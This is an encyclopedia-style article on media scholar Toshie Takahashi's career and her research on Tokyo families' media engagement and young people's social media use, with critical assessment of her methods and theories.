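# Toshie Takahashi: career and research, from media audiences to artificial intelligence

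## Education, university posts and visiting fellowships

Toshie Takahashi (高橋利枝) is a Japanese media scholar and a professor at Waseda University, a private university in Tokyo. She studies how people use communication technology in daily life. She began with television viewers in the 1990s, moved on to mobile phones and social media in the 2000s, and has worked mostly on artificial intelligence and robots since about 2016. She is also an associate fellow of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), an AI research centre at the University of Cambridge.

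In *Media and Communication in the Age of AI* (2025), a Waseda Weekly interview for the university's students, Takahashi defines her field, "media communication", as the study of how technology shapes human behaviour, thought and society. She points out that "media" shares a root with "mediate", so the field covers every means people have used to send each other messages, from signal fires and carrier pigeons to ChatGPT. She trained in a narrower branch of the field, and most of her later ideas come from it.

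### Audience research

Audience research is the study of how people use, interpret and respond to media. While other media scholars examine a television programme or the companies that make it, audience researchers ask viewers when they watched, with whom, what else they were doing and what they made of it. The programme alone can't answer these questions, since two people may watch the same news bulletin and disagree about what it meant. Researchers have long disagreed about how much power viewers have. Some treated the audience as a mass on which messages act. Others, in a tradition usually known as "active audience", stressed that people choose what to watch, interpret it in their own way, and ignore or dispute much of it.

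On the *Audiences* page of her website, Takahashi (2012) describes three early projects. The first was a survey conducted from 1995 to 1998 by a team called the Active Audience Research Group. The team questioned subscribers to a cable television service in Musashino and Mitaka, two cities in western Tokyo, because homes with cable had an unusually wide choice of media for the time.

For the second project, Takahashi held short interviews with 26 people outside Kensington Palace and in Hyde Park in September 1997, in the week between the death of Princess Diana and her funeral. She asked them about the intense news coverage. Earlier research on such "media events" had tended to treat the audience as one passive mass, and she wanted to see how much its members differed. Her interviewees had done more than watch television, so they could hardly represent the worldwide audience, but they could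 still show that its members were not all alike. For the third project, from 1999 to 2003, she studied families in the Tokyo area through ethnography, which involves long contact with people in their daily lives. This research became her doctoral thesis.

### Training

Takahashi took her first degree, a BSc in mathematics, at Ochanomizu University, a women's university in Tokyo, before moving into the social sciences. Her mathematical training may have influenced her later work. In *Human First Innovation*, the slides for a London talk, Takahashi (2019) uses chaos theory and the "butterfly effect" to explain her model of communication.

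She then moved to the University of Tokyo for an MA in sociology and stayed on for doctoral study. The Japanese profile in *TAKAHASHI, Toshie*, her entry in Waseda University's database of researchers, records her status as 単位取得満期退学, which means that she completed the required credits and left at the end of the permitted period without taking the degree. This status is recognised in Japan, and humanities scholars there often put it on their CVs. Her English biographies go straight from the MA to London.

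Takahashi's doctorate in media and communications is from the London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE). Sonia Livingstone supervised her thesis, *Media, Audience Activity and Everyday Life*, which is about how people in Japan use the media and other information and communication technology (ICT). Livingstone went on to start EU Kids Online, a study of children's internet use across many countries, in which Takahashi later took part. Roger Silverstone and Nick Couldry, also of LSE, sat on the committee for her "upgrade", the stage at which a British university decides whether a research student may proceed to a PhD.

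Takahashi lists David Morley of Goldsmiths College and John Tomlinson of Nottingham Trent University as the thesis examiners. Their fields matched the two halves of the thesis, which applied largely Western theory to Japanese homes. Morley's 1980 study of the BBC programme *Nationwide*, a founding work of active-audience research, compared how groups of viewers from different backgrounds interpreted the same broadcast. Tomlinson was known for his work on globalisation and culture.

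The title page of Takahashi's thesis is dated 2002, but the date on her website is 2003. The most likely explanation is that she submitted it in 2002 and received the degree in 2003, but this is a guess.

### Posts and visits

She started her first university job in Japan, at Juntendo University, in April 2002, which by her own dating was before her doctoral project ended. The table below uses the dates from a Waseda University entry updated on 27 April 2026. *Dr. Toshie Takahashi*, a speaker biography from the engineering society IEEE TEMS, also identifies the parts of Cambridge and Columbia that hosted her 2018–19 visits.

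| Dates | Institution | Title | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2002 – March 2006 | Juntendo University | Lecturer | Post |
| April 2006 – April 2012 | Rikkyo University | Associate professor | Post |
| March – August 2010 | University of Oxford, Department of Education | Visiting research fellow | Visit |
| August 2010 – August 2011 | Harvard University, Berkman Center | Faculty fellow | Visit |
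| April 2012 – present | Waseda University | Professor | Post |
| September 2018 – August 2019 | University of Cambridge, CFI | Visiting scholar | Visit |
| April – September 2019 | Columbia University, Weatherhead East Asian Institute | Visiting scholar | Visit |
| May – September 2019 | Harvard University, Berkman Klein Center | Faculty associate | Affiliation |
| January 2021 – present | University of Cambridge, CFI | Associate fellow | Affiliation |

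At Waseda, Takahashi teaches in the School of Culture, Media and Society and has a second affiliation with the Graduate School of Political Science. Her *Profile* also lists an affiliation with Waseda's Institute for AI and Robotics.

The 2010 and 2011 visits grew out of existing research partnerships. From 2009 to 2011 Takahashi held a grant from the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science, a government funding agency, to compare young people's use of digital media in Japan, the United States and Britain. Her partners were Livingstone at LSE, Chris Davies at Oxford and Urs Gasser, executive director of the Harvard centre that hosted her. She had also given a talk at Oxford's Department of Education in March 2009, a year before she arrived there as a fellow.

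Takahashi's visits in 2018 and 2019 overlap, so she cannot have been in full-time residence for all of them. Waseda treats them as a single overseas research period, devoted to comparing the social and cultural effects of AI in Japan and the United States. *Appearances*, the list of talks on her website, includes talks in London, New York and Boston in April 2019.

### What the titles mean

Takahashi worked for Juntendo, Rikkyo and Waseda. The other institutions in the table were hosts or partners, and she kept her job in Japan throughout. For instance, when the Berkman Center announced its 2010–11 fellows, it introduced her as "of Rikkyo University".

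The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) asks visiting scholars to hold a PhD and have an academic career under way, normally with a job at another university, according to its *Prospective Visitors*. They stay for between a month and a year and do their own research without supervision. They pay £200 plus £300 a month, or £3,800 before tax for a full year, and get an email account, use of the university library and invitations to seminars. These terms apply to visits from October 2024 onward, and those of 2018 may have been different.

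Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society is a research centre founded in 1997 with a gift from Jack N. and Lillian R. Berkman. Its original purpose was to explore cyberspace and help develop it. It was called the Berkman Center until 2016, when it took its present name in what its director called a "new beginning". It has recently turned towards AI, as Takahashi has, and hired its first "Chief AI Scientist" in 2025.

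Harvard Law School's *Berkman Klein Center announces 2016-2017 community* distinguishes fellows, who work mainly in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from faculty associates, who take part from institutions around the world. As a fellow, Takahashi was to contribute to the centre's working group on youth and media policy by studying how "digital natives", people who have grown up with the internet, used it in three countries. The centre paid some of its fellows. Its call for the following year offered a stipend with an academic fellowship meant for rising scholars, who were required to live nearby, but this doesn't establish whether Takahashi, a professor visiting from Japan, received one.

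Under its current rules, the Berkman Klein Center appoints faculty associates by invitation from its senior staff and faculty directors, and does not take applications. It describes the associates as a mixture of "long-time collaborators" and "new friends". By 2019 Takahashi was clearly a long-time collaborator. She used the appointment to plan a survey of young people and AI with the centre, and in May 2019 she spoke at a United Nations summit in Geneva with Sandra Cortesi, who had been a Berkman fellow in the same year as her.

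Biographies disagree about when Takahashi's Harvard appointment ended. Waseda gives September 2019 as the end date, and the Berkman Klein Center's *Alumni* lists her as a former faculty fellow and faculty associate. The biography attached to an April 2021 interview, TBCY's *Toshie Takahashi, Professor, Institute of AI and Robotics, Waseda University, Tokyo*, still lists the Harvard title as current. It is probably out of date, because the author note under her Japanese post announcing her Cambridge fellowship, *ケンブリッジ大学「知の未来」研究所のアソシエイト・フェローに就任致しました!*, already listed the Harvard role as a former one.

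The Cambridge fellowship is the affiliation that continues. CFI studies the nature, ethics and impact of AI. It began with a £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research. CSaP's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* describes its aim as building a community of researchers from many disciplines with links to technologists and policymakers. Its partners were at Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley. Since November 2023 CFI has been one of three centres in the Institute for Technology and Humanity, according to the institute's *About*. One of the others studies risks of human extinction, and the other works on what it calls human-inspired AI.

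Associate fellows work with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) from outside its staff. The centre distinguishes its core team, at Cambridge, Berkeley and Imperial, from "an extended network of Associate Fellows from across the globe who collaborate with us". It doesn't define the role further or set duties, hours or a term. By contrast, the salaried post of associate teaching professor that CFI advertised in 2023 was half time, for three years in the first instance, with named duties, a closing date and interviews. Takahashi's fellowship is therefore good evidence that CFI regards her as a collaborator, but it is not a second professorship.

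The English version of the Waseda Weekly interview calls CFI the "Cambridge University Future of Knowledge Institute". This is because Takahashi's Japanese name for the centre is 「知の未来」研究所, and 知 can mean either "intelligence" or "knowledge".

### Advisory and editorial work

Takahashi's public roles in Japan are mostly with the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which oversees telecommunications and broadcasting. Since January 2023 she has been a member of its Information and Communications Council, and since March 2025 she has chaired a ministry study group on how people should relate to digital technology in the society of the future. She has also been an expert adviser to the AI Impact Alliance since 2019.

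Takahashi joined the editorial board of the American journal *Television and New Media* in 2012 and the international advisory board of the British journal *Global Media and Communication* in 2018. In December 2022 she became a guest editor of the *International Journal of Social Robotics*, which publishes research on robots that interact with people.

Waseda University's entry on Takahashi still lists her as a current member of the technology advisory committee of the Tokyo 2020 Olympic and Paralympic Games, which she joined in 2016. That role has certainly lapsed, since the Games took place in 2021. The same entry dates her book *Audience Studies* to 2009 in one place and 2010 in another. Its English and Japanese versions also differ on the Telecommunication social science award, which her book on young people and digital media won in March 2017. The English version has "the first prize",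 while the Japanese has 入賞, which means winning a prize but does not by itself indicate a rank.

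## Audience engagement: the study of thirty Tokyo families

In *Media, Audience Activity and Everyday Life* (2002), Takahashi began by asking whether the audience is active, a question media scholars had debated for decades. Digital technology had renewed interest in it because viewers could now choose among more than a hundred channels and send their own messages. But she dropped the question by the end of the first chapter because researchers meant so many different things by "active" that a yes or no answer would not be informative.

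### What "active" meant

Scholars who saw audiences as passive mostly worried about the media's influence. In his theory of media imperialism, Herbert Schiller argued that American media were extending American cultural control over weaker countries. Several research traditions argued that audiences were active. "Uses and gratifications" researchers, many of them American, asked what people do with the media rather than what the media do to people. In Britain, Stuart Hall argued that viewers can negotiate with or oppose the meaning a broadcaster prefers, as Morley's study of *Nationwide* viewers later showed. Japanese researchers had their own tradition, *joho kodo* or "information behaviour", which covers everything from watching television to writing a diary or making a photocopy.

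In this literature, Takahashi finds five tests of whether people are active. They may count as active if they go out and do something instead of watching television at home, if they select and send information, if the media fail to influence them, if they resist the dominant ideology, or if they take part in public debate. A person can easily pass one test and fail another. Someone who spends the evening browsing satellite channels is actively processing information, but is also staying home to watch television.

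Takahashi thinks that passive and active views of the audience were both present in every period of media research. Herta Herzog's 1940 study of a radio quiz show, for example, was the first work of uses and gratifications research, but Herzog described what listeners took for education as "passive absorption". Media scholars often describe the field's history as a pendulum, which swung from passive to active in the 1940s, back in the late 1960s as television spread, and to active again in the 1980s as new media arrived. Takahashi finds this too neat. It also implies that active audiences are unaffected by media, which doesn't follow, because a viewer can choose a programme carefully and still believe all of it.

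Takahashi replaces the question of whether audiences are active with the question of how they engage with media in everyday life. Her term "audience engagement" covers all the ways people involve themselves with media, which lets her study together activities that other researchers had treated separately. One of her examples is a woman who picks television dramas for their characters, understands them through her own experience, discusses them with friends and then looks up the programme's website, which makes her more attached to the programme.

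The change of question leaves the pessimists' original concern unresolved, because even a rich description of how people engage with a programme doesn't measure how much it has influenced them. Schiller, whom Takahashi had interviewed in New York in 1994, was unimpressed by research showing that viewers in different countries interpreted the American soap opera *Dallas* differently. People can disagree about a programme and still absorb its values.

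### The fieldwork

Takahashi studied thirty families in the Tokyo area from April 2000 to December 2001. Every home had cable or satellite television, and at least one person in every family had internet access. Most of the adults were in their twenties and thirties, and several were single. She visited repeatedly, for two hours to a whole day, and occasionally stayed the night. She interviewed people with and without a tape recorder, watched television with them, and went with them to their offices and to see their friends.

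Takahashi found it difficult to gain access to families' homes. In Tokyo even close friends tended to treat her as an honoured guest, keeping her in the living room and bringing out a good teacup. During the pilot stage she had to give up on one family because an adult son refused to let her in and angrily told his sister that they shouldn't expose their private lives to an outsider. She therefore relied on informants to introduce her to others.

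Takahashi's informants were early adopters of new technology, mostly middle or upper class and well educated. She says she aimed to document diversity, not to generalise. She analysed all the material herself. In research of this kind, a second person often sorts the interviews into categories independently, to check that the categories are not just one researcher's impression. Takahashi didn't have the resources for this, but she discussed her analysis with colleagues and asked informants whether they agreed with it.

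A single case is enough to support some of Takahashi's findings. Hiroshi, 31, had lost contact with his parents for several years after he left his home town against their wishes. When his daughter was born he began to email them photographs, they wrote back, and by the time of the study he was looking for a job near them. His case shows that email can repair family relationships. Takahashi also contrasts her cases with a survey by Hakuhodo, an advertising company, which had concluded that the internet did little for relationships between relatives. The survey doesn't conflict with cases like Hiroshi's, because 35.6% of respondents thought that email and the internet would deepen ties with relatives who lived apart, compared with 69.4% for friends.

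The answer is weaker when she writes about how common something is, as she does with the "prevalence" of uncritical viewing. It also doesn't address the lack of a second coder, since a researcher looking for diversity can misread people as easily as one looking for averages.

### Seven modes of engagement

The table lists the modes that Takahashi identified. The names are the ones she uses for her informants, who remained anonymous.

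| Mode | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | Look for information that suits their work, home or interests | Ryo, 31, followed the news on television, in his car, on his office computer and on his phone |
| Connectivity | Use media to reach people or places elsewhere | Satoko, 32, who had lived in New York as a child, watched CNN while her baby slept |
| World-creation | Build a personal world out of media and goods | Minako, 34, moved from Italian football to Italian lessons, food and wine |
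| Para-social interaction | Form a one-sided relationship with someone on the screen, or identify with them | Jun, 27, who had dreamed of being a wedding adviser, cried along with one in a documentary |
| Utility | Use media for a practical or social purpose | Keiko, 35, watched Bollywood films to relieve stress |
| Interpretation | Accept what they see or question it | Chika, 20, distrusted political news that her mother believed |
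| Participation | Give their views in public | Naoki, 35, thought ordinary people should leave policy to the experts |

Takahashi began her fieldwork with a somewhat different list of modes, drawn from earlier research. She later dropped "selectivity" and "diffusion" (passing on news through social networks) as separate modes, and she added connectivity and world-creation because of what she saw. The modes still overlap a good deal. For example, Minako exchanged emails with other Japanese lovers of Italy, which is connectivity as much as world-creation.

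Takahashi lists participation mainly because she found so little of it. She reports that nobody had taken part in the media in any way, and that people found the idea frightening or pointless. She must mean volunteering an opinion, because two of her informants had given interviews to journalists. Norika, 20, became a more critical viewer after appearing in a television street interview in which the interviewer supplied the question she was supposed to ask. Akira, 40, found that a newspaper had replaced his account of an accident with the reporter's own, so he cancelled his subscription and began comparing headlines from several sources online.

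### Aiko and Ataro

One couple shows how the modes fit together. Aiko and Ataro, both 35, had two daughters, aged one and four, and shared a house with Ataro's parents. Ataro was a marketing executive at Toshiba and usually got home after midnight. He called his household "a family without a father". Aiko hated housework and found it hard to leave the house for more than fifteen minutes. When Takahashi asked what home meant to her, she said she felt that she lived for television.

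Much of Aiko's viewing centred on SMAP, a popular boy band. She covered the fridge with pictures of its members, went to fan events, and read the band's website and emailed friends during the one hour a day when the children slept. She was convinced that she knew what one of the singers, Nakai, was really like behind his clumsy television manner. When Takahashi asked about her husband, Ataro, Aiko brightened and described how similar their habits were, even in how they used hair conditioner. Takahashi then realised that Aiko was talking about Nakai. Over two years of visits, the collection of photographs grew, while Ataro began to work weekends as well. Takahashi concluded that Nakai had become "a kind of substitute husband or lover".

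This is one researcher's interpretation of a few conversations, and a second coder might have been useful. It is also incomplete, as Takahashi recognises, because SMAP gave Aiko company as well as an escape. At her children's kindergarten, mothers and teachers who would normally have kept a polite distance talked about the previous night's show. One teacher came in after a concert and told everyone to look out for her pink sweater on television.

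Aiko planned her day around the band, and collected, organised and made friends through it. She also left one channel on most of the day as background noise, used cartoons to keep the children quiet, and had no interest in politics. Her behaviour is easier to describe than to classify as active or passive viewing, and that difficulty is the best argument for Takahashi's change of question.

Ataro's life centred on the office. About a third of the forty or so people in his department had lived abroad for more than two years, and those colleagues went home at six. He called them *gaijin*, "foreigners", although they were Japanese. The company judged its staff by results, so he could probably have gone home too, but he felt he "can never, never do that". Aiko complained that he at least had somewhere else to go.

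### Uchi

In Takahashi's terms, Ataro had an *uchi* at work and Aiko had one only at home. *Uchi* means "inside", and also a person's house or family, and its opposite is *soto*, "outside". The anthropologist Chie Nakane had used the pair in the 1960s to explain Japanese society. In her account, each person belongs to a single uchi, typically the home for a housewife and the company for a salaried man. She described the uchi as closed, hierarchical and held together by constant face-to-face contact among its members.

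Takahashi keeps the term uchi but changes the theory behind it, defining an uchi as a close social group that people create, and have to keep recreating, through their dealings with each other. People can belong to several at once, and members don't need to be in the same room. She distinguishes three forms of uchi.

Members of a traditional uchi deliberately keep up older ties of loyalty and rank, usually because this makes them feel secure. Ichiro, 31, had planned to spend his working life at one bank, but it nearly went bankrupt and he had to look for another employer. He was afraid of losing his new job as well. After a six-night business trip on which he slept in a hotel for only two nights, he went straight to the office and then out drinking with his bosses. He described this to Takahashi as "really Japanese", so he knew he was following tradition.

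In a modern uchi, people use media to escape or loosen such ties. Ryo, Hiroshi and two friends worked on different floors of the same company and gossiped all day through a messaging program that bypassed the company's servers. Jun, who felt isolated in his father's firm, set up a website for people in his home town of Mitaka because he "wanted to make the community flat". In August 2000 about twenty of them, aged five to forty-five, met and danced in a local festival. They were still meeting every two months at the time of the research.

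A global uchi extends across national borders, which is possible once a group no longer depends on a shared place. Two brothers in the study stayed up until midnight for a live football match and felt connected to fans around the world. Takahashi discusses them as an example of connectivity, but their experience gives some idea of how belonging to a global uchi feels.

Nakane's work belongs to *nihonjinron*, a large literature on Japanese identity. Critics such as Yoshio Sugimoto and Harumi Befu object that it treats the Japanese as all alike and lends itself to nationalism. Takahashi also rejects the idea of a uniform Japan, but she argues that a concept can still be useful after the theory it came from is rejected. People may distinguish insiders from outsiders without all drawing the line in the same place, and there is no reason to think that only the Japanese do it. Ataro's case supports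 her, since he treated some people in a Japanese office as insiders and others as outsiders.

Takahashi is less careful when she links uncritical viewing to *sunao*, a trusting and unquestioning attitude that the Japanese regard as a virtue, and the lack of participation to a wider reluctance to express oneself. She had no comparison group outside Japan, so she couldn't know whether British viewers would have been more sceptical or keener to write to the newspapers. In her interviews, Chika and another daughter, Reika, both questioned news that their mothers accepted, a difference that national character can't explain. Takahashi more convincingly attributes it to experience, since Chika was studying politics and Reika had lived in Indonesia for a year. One father put the Japanese dislike of debate down to "our DNA". His remark is good evidence that nihonjinron is popular, but it doesn't show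 that the theory is true.

### Making media studies less Western

Takahashi's use of uchi is part of a larger argument about concepts in the social sciences. Anthropologists distinguish *emic* concepts, which come from inside a particular culture, from *etic* ones, which are supposed to work everywhere. Takahashi suspects that many social science concepts treated as etic are really Western emic ones. Japanese audience researchers had often borrowed American questionnaires and explained any differences in the answers by Japanese culture, while Nakane had relied almost entirely on Japanese concepts. Takahashi wants to try out Western concepts in Japan, offer Japanese ones to researchers elsewhere, and keep whatever proves useful.

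In a 1986 study of eighteen London families, Morley treated the remote control as a symbol of power and found that men had more control over what the family watched. One of Takahashi's informants, Atsushi, 38, was also sure that he was in charge of his. But Masatoshi, 54, said he let his daughter Maki have the remote so that she would stay in the living room instead of using the internet elsewhere. Maki said that he fell asleep holding it and she quietly took it away. Aiko controlled the remote in her home, and Ataro had to go downstairs and negotiate with his parents if he wanted to watch something else. Takahashi concludes that families use the remote control to stay close as well as to exercise power. This is not peculiar to Japan, and researchers could look for it in London families too.

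Her attempt to use uchi in place of gender is less convincing. She found that people whose main uchi was the home looked up recipes and children's clothes, while people whose main uchi was the office looked up share prices and clients. But the first group were mostly housewives and the second mostly men, so gender predicts the same difference. Takahashi admits that the two may coincide. To separate them, she would have needed many more families like that of Tadashi and Taeko, who both worked full time and left the housework to whoever was free, usually Tadashi.

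### The complexity model

Takahashi also wanted to connect what happens in one living room with changes in Japan as a whole. She used complexity theory, the study of systems whose many interacting parts can produce an order that nobody planned, as buyers and sellers produce an economy. Her "complexity model of audiences" has three levels, and interaction, self-organisation and adaptation take place at each.

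A person's needs, beliefs and emotions interact with one another, and the person also interacts with other people and with media. From these interactions, the person organises a sense of identity. Takahashi calls this process "self-creation", in which people keep remaking themselves, partly from the images, values and ideas they find in the media. The sociologist John Thompson had written about "self-formation" in similar terms, but Takahashi allows people more creative freedom than he did. The idea came to her partly from a friend whose family values had changed under the influence of Spanish soap operas on satellite television.

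People also have to adapt to outside pressure. They can resist it, accommodate it when they have little power to do otherwise, or appropriate something from it for their own purposes. They often do all three. For example, Naoki was an engineer at Nissan when French managers took over. He complained bitterly that they had no sense of obligation, but he worked their way when he was with them and began to go home by seven o'clock, as they did.

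The next level is the group. A family takes shape as its members interact with each other and with other groups, and it adapts the way individuals do. For example, a couple may adopt a new idea of marriage but still give way to what employers and relatives expect of them.

The top level is culture, which emerges as individuals and groups exchange values and mix local and foreign material. Takahashi draws on Hall to describe three ways cultures adapt to globalisation: a national identity may erode (accommodation), it may harden (resistance), or people may appropriate elements from abroad and form new, hybrid identities.

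The levels influence each other. People create groups and cultures, which then limit what people can make of themselves. Takahashi's diagram of the model has a much larger arrow for "power", which comes from groups and culture, than for individual self-creation, because her fieldwork had convinced her that tradition still strongly influenced daily life in Japan. Any of these systems can reach an "edge of chaos", where it either breaks down or reorganises itself. For a person, this might be a turning point such as a divorce. Takahashi wondered whether the internet might bring Japan a third great opening to the outside world, after the Meiji Restoration of 1868 and the defeat of 1945.

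Takahashi says she uses complexity more as a metaphor than as a mathematical or predictive model, and it is hard to think of a finding that would have counted against her model. Ichiro reinforced the hierarchy at his company. Koutaro, a 37-year-old hairdresser, spent years deferring to the hierarchy at his salon and then built up a more equal group of younger colleagues alongside it. The model fits both men equally well, so it doesn't explain why they differed. The explanation lies in the details of their lives. Ichiro had just seen one employer fail, while Koutaro had become one of the salon's most popular stylists. Similarly, media bring some of her families together and drive others apart, and she allows that the media may be a "neutral instrument" that people use for either purpose.

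Takahashi also claims that statistics rests on linear mathematics, so only qualitative methods can deal with non-linear phenomena. This is wrong, and surprising from someone with a mathematics degree. Statisticians use many non-linear methods, and chaos theory is itself a branch of mathematics. Edward Lorenz, whom she calls Edward Lawrence, came across the butterfly effect while running weather equations on a computer.

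The model is more useful as a reminder to look beyond viewing itself. Someone who studied only Aiko's viewing would have missed the kindergarten, Ataro's office and the expectations that kept her at home.

### The book

*Audience Studies* (Takahashi, 2010), the fifth volume in a Routledge series on internationalising media studies, brought this work to a wider academic readership. Takahashi kept the thesis's three main themes of engagement, uchi and self-creation, and still based them on the Tokyo ethnography. Waseda's records give conflicting dates for the book, probably because they refer to different formats, since a library record for the electronic edition has the earlier year, 2009.

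Takahashi seems to have added mostly a new framing. In her thesis she wrote of "de-Westernising" media studies, while the second chapter of her book is about "internationalising" the study of audiences from a Japanese perspective. The new word suits the series and fits her argument better, since she had never wanted to throw out Western concepts.

Reviews of *Audience Studies* are hard to find, so it is difficult to say what other scholars thought of it. A Japanese catalogue of university libraries lists 28 holdings of the book, which is some evidence of academic interest in Japan. Routledge advertised it as a study of "some of the world's most advanced ICT users". That was a fair description of the thirty families when Takahashi visited them, but the fieldwork was about eight years old when the book came out, and Facebook and the iPhone had launched since.

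## Young people, social media and self-creation

The Tokyo families of 2000 and 2001 had email, websites and messaging programs. By 2007 young people in the city also used social networking sites, where they kept a profile and a list of friends. Takahashi looked on these sites for uchi, or close social groups, and for self-creation, her term for the way people keep remaking themselves.

### MySpace or Mixi?

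Mixi was the dominant site in Japan. Global Voices' *Japan* (2008) reported that it had over ten million members and that users tended to hide behind fake names and photos. Some also had a page on MySpace, an American site. Takahashi wrote in *Youth and Digital Media* (2012), a list of her projects, that researchers had written a great deal about self-expression on such sites but little about how it varied between cultures. She studied young people in the Tokyo area from 2007 to 2009, again through ethnography, and published the results in 2010 as "MySpace or Mixi?".

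The article's design has an advantage because Takahashi observed the same people on both sites. A comparison of Japanese people on Mixi with Americans on MySpace might only show that the Japanese users were more reserved people, but that can't explain why one person hides on Mixi and shows off on MySpace.

Takahashi found that her informants moved back and forth between Mixi and MySpace. According to Thomson and Ito (2012) in *The effect of relational mobility on SNS user behavior*, she found that Mixi offered security and stable relationships, which she associated with Japanese culture, while MySpace offered the free self-expression she associated with North America. On MySpace her informants mostly dealt with people they had met online, so they could try out another identity there. She called this "bricolage", the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's word for making something new out of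 odds and ends.

The Japan Times' *Web society opts to stay anonymous* (2008) described the same behaviour in Kae Takahashi, a 20-year-old Tokyo woman who shares the researcher's surname. On MySpace she gave her name, modelled clothes she had designed and wrote in English about her love life, but her Mixi page didn't identify her. Her friends presumably knew the page was hers, so the anonymity would have hidden her identity only from other people.

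In a study published by Hokkaido University, Robert Thomson and Naoya Ito saw a similar pattern among Japanese people who used both Mixi and Facebook, but they thought Takahashi's explanation wouldn't work there. A second identity makes sense among strangers on MySpace, but most of the respondents' Facebook contacts, like their Mixi contacts, were people they had met in person, who could see the difference.

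Thomson and Ito proposed that people were responding to "relational mobility", which is how easily people can form new relationships and leave old ones. Where mobility is low, as it tends to be in Japan, friends are hard to replace, so people feel more committed to them and disclose less about themselves. Thomson and Ito assumed that Mixi resembled Japanese society in this respect and that Facebook, where their respondents had many more foreign friends, resembled American society. In their view, people adapt to the relationships on each site, whereas Takahashi sees them as moving between two sets of cultural values and experimenting with who they are.

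In early 2011 Thomson and Ito surveyed 131 Mixi users online. Of these, 78 also used Facebook and 53 used Twitter, although the paper's abstract describes all 131 as Facebook users. On each site, they scored people 1 for showing neither their real name nor their face, 2 for showing one and 3 for showing both. The Facebook users averaged 1.59 on Mixi and 2.59 on Facebook. Only five of the 78 thought they were a different person on Mixi than offline, and only one thought so about Facebook, which counts against the idea that these users were trying out identities.

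The survey doesn't settle the matter, since Thomson and Ito didn't measure relational mobility. They admit that people may show their faces on Facebook because of its design, or even its name. They also found that Twitter users who considered themselves "international" disclosed more on the site than others did. They attributed this to an awareness of how relationships work in more mobile societies, but it fits Takahashi's account at least as well, because these people all used the same site and differed in how they saw themselves.

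### Japan, the United States and Britain

A study of Tokyo alone can't show whether young people's behaviour reflects Japanese culture or their age. In her comparison of Tokyo with Oxford and Harvard, Takahashi asked whether cultural differences still matter when everyone has the same technology, a question she put to a London audience in *Always on and Connected* (Takahashi, 2014).

Takahashi describes the fieldwork in *Cross-cultural research on Digital Natives* (2012), the final report on the grant. She interviewed people aged 12 to 23 in all three countries, several times each and for two hours at a time, in schools, homes, dormitories and workplaces. She found them through "snowball sampling", in which contacts introduce people they know, and tried to vary their schooling, ethnicity, class and family income. The transcripts ran to thousands of pages. She doesn't give the number of interviewees,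 so it is hard to judge how reliable her proportions are.

The three groups had a lot in common. Takahashi wrote in a newspaper article, *Digital Natives* (2014), that many of those she interviewed never switched off their phones and slept with them next to their pillows. Akari, a 19-year-old student quoted in Takahashi's *Japanese Youths Engaging with Mobile ICTs* (2013), answered messages during the night and didn't remember doing so in the morning. Young people in all three countries enjoyed being in constant contact but felt they had to reply quickly and look sociable. Many called themselves addicted. Nearly all the young people used Wikipedia, although they had learned at school not to trust it.

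The table lists the main differences.

| | Japan | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploaded their own videos | A few people | About half | A third |
| Name and face in videos | Often hidden | Shown | Shown |
| Usual search engine | Yahoo | Google | Google |
| Watched television away from the TV set | Mainly on phones | Mainly on computers | Mainly on computers |
| Site they were leaving for Facebook | Mixi | MySpace | Bebo |

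Some of these differences have little to do with values. Japanese phones had offered internet access since 1999, and American pupils needed a computer for their homework, which partly explains why they watched television on different devices. The difference in video uploads looks more cultural, since some British and American interviewees said they wanted to stand out. But that difference didn't last, and the *Youth and Media* section of Takahashi's blog includes a 2016 talk on Japanese video sharing called "It's Now Cool to Share". National culture can't fully explain a habit that changed within five years.

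Takahashi also discusses *kuuki*, literally "air", the mood of a situation that everyone in it is supposed to respect. People who ignore it risk being disliked or left out. Young Americans and Britons felt the same pressure to reply, so kuuki can't be the reason young people feel it, though it may well affect what happens to a Japanese student who doesn't reply.

Takahashi calls the wider process "mobile communicisation". The critic Raymond Williams had used the term "mobile privatisation" to describe how television and radio let suburban families stay in touch with the world from inside a private home. The young people Takahashi studied used phones to get away from home and school and be with their friends. But the groups they formed soon had unwritten rules that constrained them too.

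Most of her interviewees had had trouble online. Some American high school students had been expelled or thrown out of clubs over photographs that other people posted, typically of drinking or parties. In Japan, pupils bullied at school also received anonymous abuse on their phones at home. Young people responded by changing their privacy settings, blocking people, moving to more closed sites or deleting their accounts. One American closed a Facebook account, fearing that leaked personal information could upend people's lives.

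### From Mixi to Line

In *Japanese Youth & Social Media*, Takahashi (2013) reports that the young people she interviewed in Japan in 2009 mainly used Mixi. By 2012 they had "Mixi fatigue" and had moved to Facebook, Twitter and Line, a Japanese messaging service launched in 2011. She dates Facebook's popularity to the Japanese release of the film *The Social Network* in January 2011. Thomson and Ito's figures support part of her account, showing that Twitter had overtaken Mixi in access numbers by early 2011, although people still spent more time on Mixi.

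Takahashi used the anthropologist Edward T. Hall's distinction between "high-context" and "low-context" cultures to explain why young people wanted both American and Japanese services. People in a high-context culture, such as Japan's, rely on the situation and their relationship to make a message clear, while people in a low-context culture, such as that of the United States, put the meaning into words. Takahashi thought Twitter, with its limit of 140 characters, suited low-context communication. Hiro, a 21-year-old student with over a thousand followers, sometimes received a flood of criticism and complained that he couldn't explain the context in so little space. Others tweeted bluntly because they imagined that only their friends were reading.

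On Line, people could talk in closed groups and send "stickers", large cartoon pictures. A student called Risa wrote "Noisy!" to her friends because their messages kept making her phone vibrate in class. Mika, 19, apologised and sent a sticker of a bear holding a love letter. Risa replied with one of Gollum from *The Lord of the Rings*, whose gesture with the ring resembles the Japanese sign for "OK". A stranger might have thought Risa was angry, but her friends understood that she wasn't.

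This is a good example of high-context communication. Some of Takahashi's informants soon had "Line fatigue" as well, because Line showed users when each member had read a message, so everyone could see who hadn't answered. That could wear people out in any country, so Hall's theory isn't needed to explain the fatigue.

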